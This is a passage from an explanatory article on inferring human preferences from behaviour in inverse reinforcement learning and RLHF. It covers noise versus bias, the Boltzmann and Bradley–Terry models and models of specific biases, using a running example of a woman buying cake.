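# Separating underlying values from noisy behaviour in preference inference

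## Why learning values from choices needs a theory of mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine learning problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw in chess, and a program learns by trial and error how to raise it. For many tasks, such as clearing a table, nobody can say exactly what the score should be. IRL instead looks for a score that would explain how people already do the task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted that many different scores fit the same behaviour. Economists began studying a closely related problem in the 1980s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust,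 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

Parking a car illustrates the terms. The state is the car's position and the direction it points. The action is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. The driver's policy specifies what they do, or how likely they are to do it, in every state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and formally represents what the driver values. The number is high for ending up between the lines and low for scraping the next car.

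Wanting to be between the lines does not turn the wheel. Something has to convert the want into steering, and it may do so badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner, and they put into it all of a person's skill, errors and biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

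p(R) = π.

A planner p and a reward function R are a decomposition of the observed policy π if together they produce it. An observer sees at most π, and so has one equation with two unknowns. Most work in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fixes p beforehand, usually by assuming that people pick the best action or something close to it, and then solves for R. The inferred R is only as good as that assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. They expect every workable model to be somewhat misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the person really chooses.

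### Why a copy is not enough

An observer who only wants a machine to park the way the driver does can skip the reward function and fit the policy directly. Researchers call this imitation learning. There are two main reasons to want the reward function anyway.

One reason to infer people's values instead of copying their behaviour is that circumstances change. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so there is little record of how Danes buy cars when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust describe how the economist Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates, which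 a model that only copied past purchases could not have predicted. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

The other reason is that people make mistakes and a copy repeats them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version of this. Suppose a model learns from several people, each equally likely to have supplied any given example, and reproduces their choices exactly. Its choices are then an average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best person's. A system meant to do better has to know what those people were trying to achieve, and therefore which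 of their choices were mistakes.

### The woman and the cake

A woman says she wants to stop eating cake. She buys cake on 7 evenings out of 10 at a bakery on her way home. This is her long-run rate, so luck over a single fortnight doesn't explain it. At least three combinations of values and mistakes are consistent with this behaviour.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Mistakes | Help that follows |
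|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake | Buying scores higher | Slips on 3 evenings in 10 | The evenings without cake | A standing order at the bakery |
| She wants to stop | Not buying scores higher | Lapses on 7 evenings in 10 | The evenings with cake | A route home that avoids the bakery, or a way to bind herself in advance |
| Her wants change | Buying scores higher on some evenings, not buying on others | Carries out whatever she wants that evening | None | Ask her each evening and do as she says |

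The choice between these readings matters in practice because help that suits one does harm under another. A standing order at the bakery helps someone who keeps forgetting to stop there, but undermines someone who is trying to give up cake.

Her saying "I want to stop" is some evidence that she does, but it is also behaviour that needs explaining, like the purchases. If she wants cake, perhaps she says it because her friends expect her to. Someone inferring her values from her behaviour has to decide whether the statement or the purchases better reflect them, and the statement alone can't settle that.

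Ignorance complicates the table further. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. The woman's 3 evenings without cake might be evenings when she wrongly believed the bakery was shut. She might also be new to the town and still finding out whether she likes what it sells. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this last case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their example is a viewer who samples many film genres before settling on thrillers. The early choices are weak evidence of the viewer's taste, even though sampling was sensible.

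*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports field experiments that resemble the cake example. In two home grocery delivery programmes, the food people chose in advance differed substantially from what they chose on the spot. When offered the chance to commit to their advance choices, about half accepted. But the people whose choices shifted most were less inclined to commit, perhaps because they did not recognise the problem. So if the woman in the cake example agreed to bind herself, that might suggest she wants to stop, but a refusal would be weak evidence that she wants the cake.

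Online platforms judge what users want largely by what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which people spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them. In this model, some changes to the content raise engagement but make users less happy, while others raise both engagement and happiness. A company that measures only time spent cannot tell which kind of change it has made.

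### Noise and bias

Mistakes come in two kinds, noise and bias, which behave very differently as data accumulate. Noise is random error, while bias consistently pushes choices in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann list time-inconsistency and loss aversion among hundreds of known biases, and add forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and false beliefs, which come from limited mental capacity.

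An observer can remove much of the noise without knowing what anyone values. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated at most 1000. The model reached a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always played the move it assigned the highest probability, instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probability. Weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move filters out blunders that only a few of them make. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the data.

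Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, identified independent errors as the condition that makes this work. They trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts whose errors were independent. Each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote doesn't correct an error that most of them make.

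Cleaning the woman's choices in the same way produces a copy of her that buys cake on 10 evenings out of 10, because cake is her most common choice. This removes her 3 mistakes if she wants cake, but raises her mistakes from 7 to 10 if she wants to stop.

Noise alone cannot explain every mistake. With two options, error that favours neither one can at worst reduce a person's choices to coin tosses, which are right half the time. If someone steadily wants to stop eating cake but eats it on 7 evenings out of 10, something must be pulling her towards it. An analyst who allows only for noise has therefore ruled out, before observing any of her choices, the possibility that she wants to stop. The most widely used assumption in IRL, that people choose worse options less often, has the same effect.

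### Prediction and identification

Even a perfect forecast of the woman's choices would not show why she makes them. Suppose a system learns to predict without error the evenings on which she will buy cake, and these turn out to be the evenings after a bad day at work. The same purchases would follow if a bad day weakened her resolve, made her value cake more, or made her less likely to forget the bakery.

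Predicting what a person will do is different from identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer about why they do it. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly but is wrong about what they value. A system with the right goal could score 100%, but a few small errors elsewhere in its model of the person would make it less accurate than the first system.

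Recent work in psychology shows how well models can predict people's choices without explaining them. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On new participants in the same experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 70 billion. Oh and Gobet treat this shared level of performance as an estimate of how much of the behaviour anyone could predict. They also write that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

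Chess is an exception because mistakes are easy to identify. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts the exact move a human player makes 57.1% of the time, natural mistakes included. The rules fix what the players are trying to do, so a strong chess engine can grade each move by its effect on the chance of winning. An observer who did not know that checkmate wins could not work out these grades from any number of recorded moves. There are no comparable rules that define what the woman is trying to do with her evenings.

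Observing choices in new circumstances does not remove the need for a theory of mistakes, because the new choices must also be classified as mistakes or not. Rawat and Rust note that a reward function can reproduce observed behaviour perfectly, differ from the true one, and then give wrong forecasts once the environment changes. A new environment can therefore provide evidence against a wrong reward function. If the bakery took orders a week ahead and the woman ordered nothing, that would seem to support the view that she wants to stop. Yet someone who thinks she wants cake could reply that she misjudges, a week ahead, how much she will enjoy it.

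### Christiano's "easy" problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an extreme case in which the observer has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the usual obstacles of scarce data and slow computers, and he considers it wide open.

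The woman's table would contain what she orders a week ahead, what she tells her doctor, and how she talks about cake after a month without it, but not which of her choices were mistakes. Machine learning researchers ordinarily consider a more accurate model a better one, but accuracy alone can't identify the mistakes, because a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To go farther, someone has to specify which parts of the behaviour to discard, and therefore which to keep. Christiano therefore regards the model of errors as the main part of the problem.

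Christiano thinks IRL can be useful in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are rational enough for a simple error model to work. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. He allows that cognitive science might supply the missing error model, but thinks it more likely to reveal that the question was badly posed. His best guess at a principled answer to what the human brain optimises is reproductive success, which is not what the woman means when she talks about cake.

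This argument rests on the difficulty of the problem, so someone more hopeful about psychology could reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with a proof, and conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake, which cannot be inferred from behaviour.

### An older version of the problem

Linguists have worked on a similar separation since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the limits of memory and attention. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb may still know the rule. Recorded speech corresponds to the policy in preference inference, and linguists try to infer the knowledge behind it.

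Researchers can sometimes check such a claim in an artificial system by examining its internal states. Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, imitates chess players of a chosen rating, so the same network blunders at a low setting and finds the best move at a high one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the low setting removed knowledge or only changed its use. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed between settings. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns those states into moves. On positions where the low setting had caused blunders, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the knowledge was largely still there. They could inspect the network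 and train the new layer on a game with right answers, whereas a linguist has to work mostly from what speakers say and their judgments about which sentences sound possible.

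## Treating mistakes as random noise

Researchers in IRL usually express the assumption that people choose worse options less often through the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If R(a) is the value of option a, then

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, including a itself. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choice, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best.

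### From Luce's rule to the Boltzmann model

The formula comes from psychology, where R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In the cake example, the woman's odds of buying cake rather than abstaining are 7 to 3. Under Luce's rule, they stay at 7 to 3 when the bakery starts selling bread rolls. If she buys a roll on some evenings, the number of evenings she buys cake and the number she abstains fall by the same proportion.

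*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out the theorem that Luce derived from this. Suppose a person has at least some chance of choosing either option in any pair, and their choices obey the rule. Then each option has a number such that the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that number. The theorem does not establish that these numbers measure what the person values. The Boltzmann model assumes this by setting each number equal to β times the option's value.

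Luce's rule fails in some simple cases, and *LESS is More* (2020) discusses the best-known one, the problem of duplicates. If the bakery puts the same cake on a second shelf, the rule keeps the odds of buying from each shelf rather than abstaining at 7 to 3. It then predicts that the woman will buy cake on 14 evenings out of 17, or 82% of the time instead of 70%, although nothing she cares about has changed.

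With only two options, the formula depends on nothing but the difference in value:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(a) − R(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to analyse paired comparisons. It now has a large role in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same request and mark the better one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a number. They adjust the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

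### Maximum entropy and sequences of actions

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the exponential curve by considering a person who settles for good enough. If an analyst knows only how far this person falls short of the best option on average, many patterns of choice fit that average. The analyst picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, to avoid assuming anything else about the person. This gives the Boltzmann model, and the size of the shortfall determines β.

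If cake is the better option for the woman by an amount D, and she misses it on 3 evenings out of 10, her average shortfall is 0.3D. Someone who tossed a coin each evening would average 0.5D. The derivation gives a positive β only when the shortfall is smaller than the coin-tosser's. If she wants to abstain, the 7 evenings she eats cake give a shortfall of 0.7D, and β is negative. Maximum entropy therefore supports the shape of the curve, but not the belief that people do better than chance.

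In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to whole sequences of actions in a method called maximum-entropy IRL. Each option is now a sequence, such as a complete route across a city, and its value is the sum of the rewards along the way. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The analyst adjusts the reward function until the predicted routes match the observed ones on average in chosen features, such as distance or miles of motorway. If the woman's evenings don't affect one another, adding their rewards means multiplying their odds, so she is (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as likely to buy cake on two evenings running as to abstain on both.

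Duplicates cause more trouble here, because sequences of actions are often nearly identical. Suppose a robot's model of a person contains twenty nearly identical paths round the left of a table and one round the right, all equally good. The formula then gives a probability of 20/21 to going left. *LESS is More* proposes a correction in which the person first chooses a feature, such as going left, and then a path with that feature.

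### What a 7 to 3 split shows

Applied to the woman's record, the two-option formula gives odds of 7/3 = exp(β (R(cake) − R(abstaining))). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides,

β × (R(cake) − R(abstaining)) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

Her choices determine this product and nothing else, however long the record.

| β | Value of cake minus value of abstaining | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | She slightly prefers cake and chooses with care |
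| 1 | 0.85 | She prefers cake and slips now and then |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She badly wants cake and chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −0.85 | She prefers to abstain and tends to do the opposite |

As long as β is positive, the analyst loses only the size of the woman's preference, but if β is negative, the same choices imply the opposite preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, like most researchers, define β as zero or above, so the direction of the preference rests on an assumption that no data can test. There is some support for this assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reject as unrealistic an earlier model in which an irrational person seeks out the worst outcome. Nobody could live that way for long, but a negative β could still describe the woman's evenings at one bakery if she has a bad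 habit there.

More options help us estimate the relative sizes of differences in value. Suppose that on 2 of her 3 evenings without cake the woman buys a roll, and on the other she buys nothing. The log odds against buying nothing are ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for cake and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the roll. The difference in value between cake and nothing is then about 2.8 times the difference between the roll and nothing, whatever β is, provided that it is the same for both.

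That condition is doubtful when the choices differ in importance. Suppose the woman would pick one flat over another 95 times out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and ln 19 ≈ 2.9, so with a single β the difference between the two flats would matter to her only about three and a half times as much as a piece of cake. More plausibly, she takes greater care over flats. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed β for all feedback, and proposes varying it between comparisons.

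Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem. If someone bought cake on 10 evenings out of 10, the estimated odds would be infinite, and the formula would put no limit on how much they wanted it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models trained on graded preferences. Once a model ranks every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 always improves the fit. They add a penalty to stop the scores from growing without limit, so the final scale depends partly on the penalty.

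The scale matters in practice whenever a learned value must be weighed against others. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) encountered this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, as reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They labelled the faster lap as preferred in each of 1,429 pairs of recorded drives, then used the labels to learn how much a driving program should value progress along the track, keeping all other weights fixed. Standard Bradley–Terry training gave a weight of 0.5, while their own method, which largely ignores pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong, gave 7.0. Programs trained with these weights averaged 277.7 and 270.7 seconds a lap, respectively.

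None of those labels was a mistake, since each one marked the faster drive as better. The reward model could not reproduce some of them by changing its one adjustable weight. Bradley–Terry training treats a pair the model can't fit like a random error, and lowers the weight to allow for it. As a result, the racing program gave too little weight to speed.

### When the error has a direction

Now suppose that the woman does want to stop, but buys cake out of habit on 7 evenings out of 10. An analyst using the Boltzmann model with a positive β considers two hypotheses, that she prefers cake or that she prefers to abstain, and assumes under each that she chooses her preferred option 70% of the time. The analyst starts with even odds. Each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by 7/3, and each evening without cake divides them by 7/3. After 10 evenings, with 7 purchases and 3 abstentions,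 the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that she prefers cake. At the same rate, they are about 880 to 1 after 20 evenings and about 26,000 to 1 after 30.

As observations accumulate, the analyst becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer, because the model excludes the true explanation.

Errors that average zero can still mislead an analyst about someone's preferences, as O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Suppose the woman values abstaining 1 unit more than cake. On 7 evenings out of 10 a passing craving makes cake seem 2 units better than it is, and on the other 3 a passing disgust makes it seem about 4.7 units worse. These errors average zero, yet she buys cake on 7 evenings out of 10. An analyst can infer her preference from her more common choice only if errors favour each option equally often. The Boltzmann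 model assumes they do, because it treats an error of a given size as equally likely to favour either option.

Methods that tolerate noise usually depend on a similar condition. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised limit, their training method reaches the same answer from noisy labels as from clean ones, provided the chance of a wrong label is below one half for every pair. If the woman wants to stop, 70% of her evenings are labelled wrongly, so the proof does not cover her case.

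### Tastes that vary instead of errors

The Boltzmann model's choice probabilities can also arise when the person makes no mistakes. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person always takes the option with the higher total. If the varying parts follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the same as in the Boltzmann model.

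The analyst decides what the varying part represents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a disturbance in how a person perceives an option's value, which makes it an error. Economists often treat it as a real change of taste that they don't observe, in which case the woman gets what she wants each evening.

The two readings imply opposite advice about a standing order for cake, and no record of her purchases could show which reading is right. With β set to 1, cake is worth 0.85 more than abstaining on average. If her 3 evenings without cake are slips, choosing for herself gains her 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59 an evening over never buying cake, and a standing order would raise this to 0.85. If her tastes vary, choosing for herself is worth ln(exp(0.85) + exp(0)) ≈ 1.20, because she buys cake on the evenings when she wants it, and a standing order would lower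 this to 0.85.

Differences between people can also look like noise. If 7 customers out of 10 always buy cake and the other 3 never do, their pooled purchases match those of one person who buys it 70% of the time. Watching each customer for a few evenings would show that their habits differ, but it would not help with the woman, whose own choices vary from evening to evening.

Benavoli and colleagues raise the further possibility that a person has no overall preference between two options. The woman may care about pleasure and about her health without having any rate at which she would trade one for the other. If she has to choose, she may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. They prove that such a person will appear to be making random errors. Developers usually collect comparisons for language models by requiring people to pick a winner, so they cannot tell from the data whether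 someone made a mistake or had no overall preference.

### Noise in recent data

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, used two sets of human comparisons of short recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. They checked the labels against the reward function that the task's designers had written. People preferred the recording with the lower reward in 60% of cases in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the human labels are exceptionally noisy, but this depends on what counts as "noise".

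Random mistakes cannot easily produce these figures. If people were judging by the designers' reward and β were positive, they would side with it more than half the time in every pair. A disagreement rate of 55% might come from labels unrelated to the reward, plus some luck. A rate of 60%, unless the sample was small, suggests that something was leading people to choose against the reward.

Treating the disagreement between viewers' labels and the reward function as noise assumes that the designers' reward function was right. That function adds up a score for each moment of a recording, but viewers might have cared more about where the pen ended up, or whether the hand looked about to drop it. If so, their labels could be accurate reports of what they wanted, and the error would lie in the designers' formula.

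Training on the labels gave inconclusive results. On the two versions of the pen task, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0, against 76.3 and 75.1 for an earlier method. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and both methods deteriorated as the share of wrong labels approached half. The pen scores look surprisingly good by comparison, but on that task their method also imitates the recorded movements, so it could have done fairly well with uninformative labels.

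Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise in language-model training more directly. They used a dataset in which people had graded one response against another on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They altered a share of the grades in one of two ways, trained a reward model on the result, and measured how often it picked the better response in RewardBench, a standard test.

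| Share of grades altered | Accuracy, grades replaced at random | Accuracy, grades shifted by one point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The model can tolerate many random grades partly because a grade drawn at random from the seven options falls on the wrong side of zero only three times in seven. When half the grades are replaced with random ones, about 21% of the clear preferences point the wrong way, and the correct ones still far outnumber them. The two sides balance only when every grade is random, and accuracy then falls close to the 50% expected from guessing.

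For the one-point shift, Afsharrad and colleagues moved each grade up or down with equal probability, so the changes had no consistent direction. A shift also could not reverse a preference, since a grade of +1 became 0 or +2, never −1. They call this shift systematic and take the results as evidence that their method handles systematic error, but both tests concern noise. A test of bias would have to move the grades in one direction, for instance always towards the longer response, and check whether the reward model learned to reward length.

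In economics, whether people seem to have stable preferences can depend on what researchers assume about noise. Researchers can ask someone to choose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. Or they can ask what certain amount the person would value as much as the gamble. If the answer is below $14, they infer that the person prefers the $14. Since the 1970s, experiments have tended to find that people take the safer option more often when choosing than their stated values imply. Many psychologists have concluded that people have no fixed preferences to measure, and instead construct preferences as they answer.

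O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 recent ones, and found that pattern in 72% and 80% of them respectively. They then asked what stable preferences should look like if both kinds of answer are noisy. Someone who prefers the $14 might choose it 60% of the time and state a value that favours it 90% of the time, because choosing is the noisier task. If errors push each way equally often, stable preferences require only that both figures be on the same side of 50%. They extended this to groups of people by assuming that tastes are spread evenly around their average and unrelated to the noise. On that test they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

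A more demanding test gave a different result. In the recent experiments, the same people both made choices and stated values, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could compare each person's answers. They assumed that tastes and errors both follow a normal distribution, and sorted the experiments into 84 groups, each sharing a valuation task. They rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of the groups. The usual pattern also disappeared, with choices more cautious than stated values in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the rest. But the stated values did not fit a normal distribution well. Across all the groups, the median answer was $2.77 above the average, whereas the two are equal in a symmetrical distribution. The rejections may therefore be due to a wrong assumption about how tastes and errors are distributed, rather than to unstable preferences.

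## Modelling specific biases, or learning them from data

An analyst who suspects that a person errs in a consistent direction can build that bias into the planner, the part of the model that turns values into choices, but has to guess which bias it is. Alternatively, the analyst can collect a large amount of behaviour and train a program to infer the planner. Researchers had tried both by 2019, mostly on simulated people. In 2026, several groups applied related ideas to the human feedback used to train language models.

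### A model of temptation

People often give too much weight to the near future. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of this, divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the person discounts. Suppose cake gives the woman pleasure worth 6 this evening and discomfort worth −10 tomorrow, a total of −4 without discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, cake is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 at the counter, so she buys it. A day earlier, it was worth 6/2 − 10/3 ≈ −0.3, so she planned not to buy it.

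*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds a planner around this formula and distinguishes two kinds of people who discount this way. A Naive person expects to want tomorrow what she wants today, so she walks home past the bakery, confident that she will resist, but gives in and buys cake. A Sophisticated person foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route to avoid the bakery. The planner also allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open, and for Boltzmann noise.

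The analyst doesn't know which of these applies, so Evans and colleagues infer them together with the person's values. They give every combination of values, beliefs, discounting and noise a starting probability, called a prior, then raise the probability of combinations that make the observed behaviour likely and lower the rest.

Their examples take place in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one, a person sets off for the café by the shortest route but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. So either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop. In another example, a person takes a long way round to the café and avoids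 the doughnut shop. A Sophisticated person might do this, but so might someone who was heading for a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it had closed.

The inferred preference changes when the analyst sees three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. Using a model that allows only for noise, the analyst infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a slip. If the model also includes temptation, the probability that she prefers the café is 59%, and it is higher if the analyst starts out thinking that high noise is unlikely. Much of this depends on her route, because on the café trip she went out of her way to avoid the doughnuts. The woman's record of 7 purchases in 10 evenings contains no such detour.

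Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same behaviour. One group of 120, who had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had seen no earlier trips, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest.

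For the three trips, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues read this as agreement with the model's 59%, but the split is too close to even to show that the group leaned either way. The model's figure is also a measure of how confident one observer should be, which is different from the share of people who hold a view.

The researchers chose to treat giving in to temptation as a mistake by putting discounting in the planner and defining the person's preference as the undiscounted total. Someone who thinks the woman is entitled to care more about this evening than tomorrow could instead put the discounting in her reward function, and then none of her purchases would be mistakes. The human judges provided an outside check, though Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative to such judgments as a priority.

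### Planning with a simplified picture

People can also choose badly because they overlook something. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe Alice, whose favourite bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is open, she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An analyst who assumes she knew the building was open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

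They turned this into a set of mazes with two goals and some easily missed openings in the walls. In the hardest case, a simulated person overlooked the openings and so reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A model that inferred only the reward function assigned high probability to the wrong preference. A second model, which also inferred whether the person had noticed the openings, identified the correct preference.

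Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. Between 98% and 99% identified the preferred goal in the three easier cases, and 70% did so in the hardest. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the second model's and 0.757 with the first's, although each figure rests on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that people might miss the openings, and would always go to their preferred goal if it seemed reachable. The experiment shows that most people can use this explanation once someone has suggested it, but it is less clear whether they would think of it themselves.

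The researchers decided in advance that missing an opening was a mistake, but few people would dispute that, and Alice would presumably agree once someone pointed the opening out. Giving in to cake is harder to classify, because the woman may know everything relevant and still buy it.

Later work reversed the problem by taking the reward function as known and inferring what a person overlooks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated drivers who gain 100 points for reaching their destination, lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice has no penalty of its own but makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, so a driver who ignores it risks hitting something.

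Banerjee and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 1,000 simulated drivers tended to ignore different objects, using 125 trips per driver. Their estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers in this model usually attend to it whatever their bias, so their driving reveals little about the bias. All these estimates depend on knowing the points, because otherwise an analyst could mistake a driver who overlooks cones for one who doesn't mind hitting them.

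### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a rational one, provided the analyst knows exactly how the person is irrational.

They used simulated people because testing the method on real people would be circular. To check an inferred reward function, a researcher needs to know the person's true one, and can learn it only from behaviour or reports that may contain the same biases.

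Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values each situation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the sum runs over each state s′ that might follow. For each s′, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′, slightly discounted by γ, and weights the total by the probability P of reaching s′. It then takes the action with the highest sum. Chan and colleagues produced different biases by changing different parts of this calculation.

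| Part changed | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimism |
| Rewards | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of rewards over time | The best moment dominates | Neglect of duration |
| Value of the future | Only the next few steps count | Short-sightedness |

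A driving simulation shows how a bias can help an analyst infer a person's preferences. A driver has to merge into another lane and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much speed matters. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whichever reward function they have. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead leave the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough about speed. An analyst who knew how far ahead the driver planned typically ended up giving the true reward function a probability of 50% for three steps, 44% for five and 25% for seven, which is the same as guessing among the four.

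In small, randomly generated problems, every bias except loss aversion, at its most favourable strength, revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did. At many other strengths, biases revealed less. Even ordinary noise can help. If the woman always chose the better option, her purchases would show only that she prefers cake. Under the Boltzmann model, how often she failed to choose cake would also show how much she prefers it, provided the analyst already knows β.

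When Chan and colleagues applied the Boltzmann model to people with other biases, the inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

A rough model of the bias usually worked better than the Boltzmann model, whether it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength or one form of short-sightedness when the person had another. Chan and colleagues knew which type of bias to assume because they had programmed it, and an analyst would need to know this too.

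### Learning the planner from data

A program may be able to learn a person's biases when nobody knows what they are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. The network took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. They could train it on observed behaviour, then look for the reward function that best explained new behaviour.

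Training the planner and the reward function together from scratch doesn't work. A person who seeks out rewards behaves exactly like one who tries to do as badly as possible on the opposite rewards. Shah and colleagues tested two ways round this problem:

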